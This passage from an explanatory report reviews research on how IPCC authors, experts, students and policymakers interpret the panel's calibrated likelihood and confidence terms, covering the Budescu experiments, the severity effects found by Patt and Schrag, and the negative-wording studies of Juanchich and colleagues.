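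Aven and Renn (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC*, object to the concepts themselves. If probability is a degree of belief, as Moss and Schneider held, an author's confidence that a finding is true is a probability, and Aven and Renn see no clear reason why authors should not express it as one. The 2010 note rules this out without resolving the conflict. Nested sets offer an answer only where confidence qualifies a likelihood. When a finding has only a confidence level, readers may still reasonably want to know how probable the finding is.

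### How authors interpret the terms

Janzwood interviewed 14 people: lead authors of four chapters in the land and ocean reports, and IPCC Bureau members who trained and supported authors. Most converted evidence and agreement into confidence more or less mechanically; medium evidence and medium agreement, for example, became medium confidence. The 2010 note contains no such formula. Two interviewees thought confidence added something, because authors who state it take responsibility for the finding instead of just describing the literature.

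Most interviewees thought of likelihood as a result from a model or statistical study, which still needed a judgement about its quality. One regarded "very confident" and "very likely" as similar levels of trust. The interviewees disagreed about whether to print both a confidence level and a likelihood. One team had used "medium confidence" in place of a likelihood for some glacier projections because its models were fairly simple, but a member admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Janzwood recommends making the practice a rule, so that authors would give no likelihood when they had only medium or low confidence in the analysis. Under that rule, the finding about climate sensitivities above 6°C would no longer include a probability.

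Some of the inconsistency had more mundane causes. Authors wrote in their evenings and weekends, and some added the terms only after finishing the text. Others had to stop themselves from using "likely" in its everyday sense, and the land report contains at least one "likely" with no obvious connection to a probability. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the group that uses likelihood most.

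In 2018, Kause and colleagues invited experts who were working on the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports to take an online survey. Of the 346 people who followed the link, many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said that they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. The figure for physical scientists is rough because only 16 of them answered these questions.

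The experts also chose confidence levels for seven combinations of evidence and agreement. Their confidence rose with both, slightly more with evidence. But when both were low, only 12% followed the 2010 note by declining to give a confidence level.

Next, Kause and colleagues asked for the range of probabilities that best matched "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high and with medium confidence. They counted an answer as correct if it lay inside the range in the 2010 note:

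| Wording | Range in the 2010 note | Answers inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test was so strict that an expert who answered 60–80% for "likely" failed, even though the note calls its boundaries fuzzy. This strictness cannot explain the drop between high and medium confidence, because the correct range was the same for both. With medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges and moved them towards 50%, so they were using the confidence level to adjust the probability, which the note does not ask readers to do.

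Kause and colleagues see a conflict between experts giving wider ranges when confidence is lower and the idea that wider ranges deserve more confidence. The two may be compatible, because an expert who learns that the IPCC has only medium confidence in "66–100%" might widen the range until it feels safe, and a range that contains the original deserves at least as much confidence. Either way, the people who write the reports do not all interpret a confidence level attached to a likelihood in the same way.

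### Checking the terms against what happened

No study seems to have compared a large set of the IPCC's likelihood statements with later observations, so nobody knows whether "likely" outcomes occur as often as the term implies.

In 2013 the Fifth Report projected with medium confidence that the global average surface temperature in 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3–0.7°C higher than in 1986–2005. *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* reports that 2016–2022 fell in the middle to warmer half of that range, and that 2023 was heading for its upper end. The forecast is for a 20-year average, so nobody can settle it before 2035. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, Frame and Stone reviewed the IPCC's 1990 warming projections favourably, but those projections came before the calibrated terms.

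The most notorious factual error was the Fourth Report's statement that Himalayan glaciers would "very likely" melt completely by 2035. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues note that the intended date was some three centuries away. The error shows that a calibrated term can lend authority to a claim nobody has checked properly, but it is little help in judging whether authors who have assessed the evidence carefully choose the right term.

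A proper test of calibration would need many findings with known outcomes, and these are hard to assemble. Many projections apply only if emissions follow a certain path, and many others concern the end of the century. Direct observation may never settle findings about the distant past. The outcomes also depend on one another, since a single unusually warm decade could decide dozens of forecasts.

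The open-ended scale also makes the terms harder to test. Because "likely" covers probabilities from 66% to 100%, a hundred independent findings rated "likely" would fit the definition whether all of them turned out true or as many as 34 turned out false. A test could therefore detect overconfidence, but not the excessive caution that Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suspect, because such caution would not violate the definition.

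## How readers understand the terms

Many people who read the IPCC's terms in a news story never see the definitions. In three studies, published in 2009, 2012 and 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how readers interpret the likelihood terms. In all three, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

### Budescu's experiments

The first study, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them reworded. For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table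 of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside every term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

| Term | IPCC's range | Median answer, words alone | Median answer, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

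The "words alone" column combines the first two groups. Access to the table helped only a little. For "very likely", 3% of the volunteers without the table and 6% of those with it gave lowest and highest values that were both inside the IPCC's range. The volunteers also differed widely, and a quarter put "very likely" below 70%.

Random mistakes explain part of the shift in average answers towards 50%. A reader who misjudges "very likely" can go only ten percentage points above 90% but ninety below it, so even random mistakes lower the average. They affect a median much less, so they don't explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely". The test sentences may have contributed to that figure. Three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as the claim that heat waves were very unlikely to "not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of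 the negatives would have given a high number.

People who stated what "very likely" and "very unlikely" meant to them in daily life gave wider and less extreme ranges than the IPCC's, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016).

The 2012 study used a nationally representative sample of Americans and found that their answers varied with their ideology and views on climate change. People who believed more strongly in climate change read predictions of it as more probable. The Illinois study had found no consistent link of this kind, perhaps because its sample was smaller and came from one university community.

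The 2014 study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave a best estimate and bounds for the probability in each. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC had printed them, together with its table, and the other saw the probability range beside each term. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of answers matched the IPCC's definitions in the first group and 40% in the second. The gain was largest for the extreme terms, with matching answers rising from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to about 37% for "very likely".

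Most participants put a "very likely" sentence at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives mean answers of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", but doesn't specify which of Budescu's studies they come from. With either reading of "very likely", someone who read in 2007 that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the recent warming would have inferred a chance of 30% or more that they had not, when the IPCC meant less than 10%.

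### Printing the range beside the word

Since 2009 Budescu's group has recommended that the IPCC print the numerical range every time it uses a term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In 2010 the InterAcademy Council also asked for numbers alongside the words. In the 2012 study the numbers helped readers of all political views, and in the 2014 study they led readers of different languages to interpret the terms more similarly. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which adapts the IPCC's scale for work on food risks, describes the research literature as unanimous in criticising the use of words alone.

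Printing the numerical ranges only partly solves the problem. In the 2014 study, most answers from readers who were shown the ranges still fell outside them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some participants may not have been able to set aside their own beliefs about the events, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions.

In 2016 Budescu proposed three changes at an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo. The IPCC would move the boundaries of the terms to match ordinary usage and stop the ranges overlapping, print a range with every term, and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allowed it. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for example, a team with better information could write "likely (65–75%)".

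Narrower ranges have some experimental support. In the 2009 study, volunteers who saw them also gave narrower ranges of their own. Their ranges for "very likely" averaged 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the IPCC's range. The 2010 guidance already recommends exact numbers where a team has them, so this proposal would mainly change how authors print those numbers.

Moving the boundaries is harder to justify. Budescu's group derived new boundaries from the everyday definitions that American participants gave, then rescored the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But the answers themselves hadn't changed, so participants understood the sentences no better than before. Adopting the new boundaries would also give "very likely" different meanings in the Sixth and Seventh Reports,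 and ranges that don't overlap would undo the IPCC's 2005 switch to open-ended ranges.

IPCC authors disagreed about the main proposal. Shreekant Gupta, who helped lead the chapter on risk and uncertainty in the 2014 mitigation report, told Verma and colleagues that the IPCC should consider it. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft that report's summary, saw no reason to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms at the launch and none had seriously objected. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms, because people tend to assume that everyone understands a word like "likely" in the same way, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication". Readers who misunderstand the word therefore have no reason to object.

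Mother Jones mentions a better argument for words, which is that they spare scientists from being too precise and let scientists with somewhat different numbers in mind agree on a word. This is an argument against narrower ranges, which each author team would have to negotiate. Authors could still print the standard range without committing to anything more, because the word already has that meaning.

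The Sixth Report kept the old format. Working Group I's 2021 summary defines the terms in a footnote and then uses the words alone.

### Unlikely but severe outcomes

Readers also adjust a term to what it describes. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), Patt and Schrag reported an experiment with 152 science students at Boston University. Half of the students played a television weather forecaster and chose one of the IPCC's seven terms for an event with a 10% chance. The other half played viewers, who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose one of the IPCC's seven probability ranges. In each half, the event was a hurricane that could devastate Boston for some students and a few early snow flurries for others.

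The forecasters tended to use stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, but the viewers gave the hurricane lower probabilities. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. In ordinary speech, speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners discount it, so the two habits cancel out. IPCC authors do not exaggerate, because their scale does not depend on severity, but readers may still discount the stated chance of a disaster.

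Patt and Schrag show why this matters with invented figures. The hurricane would cause $10 million of damage and the snow $10,000, and each has a 10% chance, so the expected losses are $1 million and $1,000. If people read the same word as 5% for the hurricane and 15% for the snow, they expect to lose $500,000 and $1,500. Both readings are wrong by five percentage points, but together they cut the total expected loss by about half, so people will prepare too little. In climate policy, the equivalent of the hurricane is an outcome such as the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

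This effect works against the one that Budescu found. Reading the terms as closer to 50% makes readers overestimate the chance of an unlikely outcome, while allowing for exaggeration makes them underestimate it if the outcome is severe. Patt and Schrag compared two events, so their experiment does not show which effect is larger for a real IPCC finding.

### Policymakers as readers

Critics objected that students do not represent the people who read IPCC reports. Patt and Dessai (2005), in *Communicating uncertainty*, therefore repeated the test with 123 people at the 2003 United Nations climate conference in Milan, including national delegates, researchers, campaigners, business representatives and journalists. The severe event was an increase in avalanches that would destroy several hundred Alpine towns and villages, and the mild one was the spread of harmless but annoying mosquitoes.

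The answers leaned in the same direction as the students', but the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. With only about 30 people for each of the four versions, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Of the 123 people surveyed, 75 had read at least part of Working Group I's 2001 report or its summary, both of which define the terms. They did no better than the 48 who had not, or than the Boston students. National delegates' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Patt and Dessai conclude that most people, except perhaps the report's own authors, interpret the words by intuition even after reading the definitions. The survey is small and more than twenty years old, but it is better evidence of how policymakers understand the terms than the lack of complaints at a launch.

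### The negative terms

The terms for low probabilities, such as "unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", are all negative. A positive phrase such as "a small probability" can express the same chance, but it makes people think about why the event might happen, while "unlikely" makes them think about why it might not. In 2020 three British researchers found that players of a computer game were less willing to evacuate an area when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when they were told there was "a small probability" of one.

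The same three researchers and a Norwegian colleague then studied what negative terms imply about the science. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people and registered their plans in advance. In one, 481 UK residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility" in several short tasks:

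| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability readers gave | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the speaker agreed with other scientists | 22% | 47% |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with them | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

For the last row, participants saw a graph of how many models projected each amount of sea level rise, then completed a sentence by choosing an amount that was "unlikely" or had "a small possibility". Most of those given "unlikely" chose an amount outside the graph's range. The 86% who passed a comprehension test did this as often as the rest, so misreading the graph does not explain the result. A reader may therefore picture an "unlikely" rise as one that no model projects, but the IPCC uses the word for outcomes with a chance of up to a third.

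In another experiment, 414 people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree. Positive wording raised the estimate by 1.17 standard deviations for rising temperatures in Australia, a very large effect, but by only 0.21 for declining rainfall in Africa. It also raised readers' ratings of the evidence behind the temperature forecast by 0.77 standard deviations, but the difference for rainfall was not significant.

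A further 802 people read a statement attributed to the IPCC about warming of 3°C. On average, they thought that 42 of 100 scientists would agree that it was "unlikely", 59 that it had "a small probability" and 62 that it had "a 10–33% probability". Rephrasing the statement as "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C" did not raise the estimate, which was 40. The wording did not significantly affect how concerned people were.

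These results may partly reflect participants' own expectations about warming rather than perceived consensus. Someone who expects 3°C of warming could doubt that many scientists would call it unlikely, without thinking that scientists disagree with one another. The last experiment, with 873 people, fits this reading. The negative wording lowered perceived consensus about temperature when emissions were low and the projected warming was less than participants expected, but it had no significant effect when emissions were high. Averaged over both cases, wording explained only about 1% of the variation in perceived consensus about temperature and 7% of the variation in concern.

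The participants in the six main experiments all lived in the UK, and Juanchich and colleagues say that researchers still need to test climate scientists and policymakers. Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought" for outcomes that the evidence supports, reserving "unlikely" for claims readers can disregard, such as that current climate change is natural. No wording is neutral, because positive phrases draw attention to the event and negative ones draw it away. The numerical range led readers to focus on the event about as often as "a small probability" did, which is another argument for printing numbers.

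The 2021 physical science report partly moved away from "unlikely", using "low likelihood" 115 times and "unlikely" 99 times. The change may make little difference, because 86% of readers still chose a reason why the event might not happen when they saw "the likelihood is low".

### Telling confidence from likelihood

All these experiments tested likelihood terms. No study seems to have asked members of the public or policymakers whether they can tell "high confidence" from "very likely", although many of the IPCC experts whom Kause and colleagues surveyed had trouble keeping the two scales apart.

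Research on negative wording gives indirect reason to expect the same of other readers. Juanchich and colleagues found that readers use a likelihood term to judge the strength of the evidence and the agreement among scientists, which are the two bases of confidence. Many of the British participants took "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagreed, although the term implies high confidence when no confidence level is given.

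This gap in the research matters because most of the calibrated terms in recent summaries express confidence.
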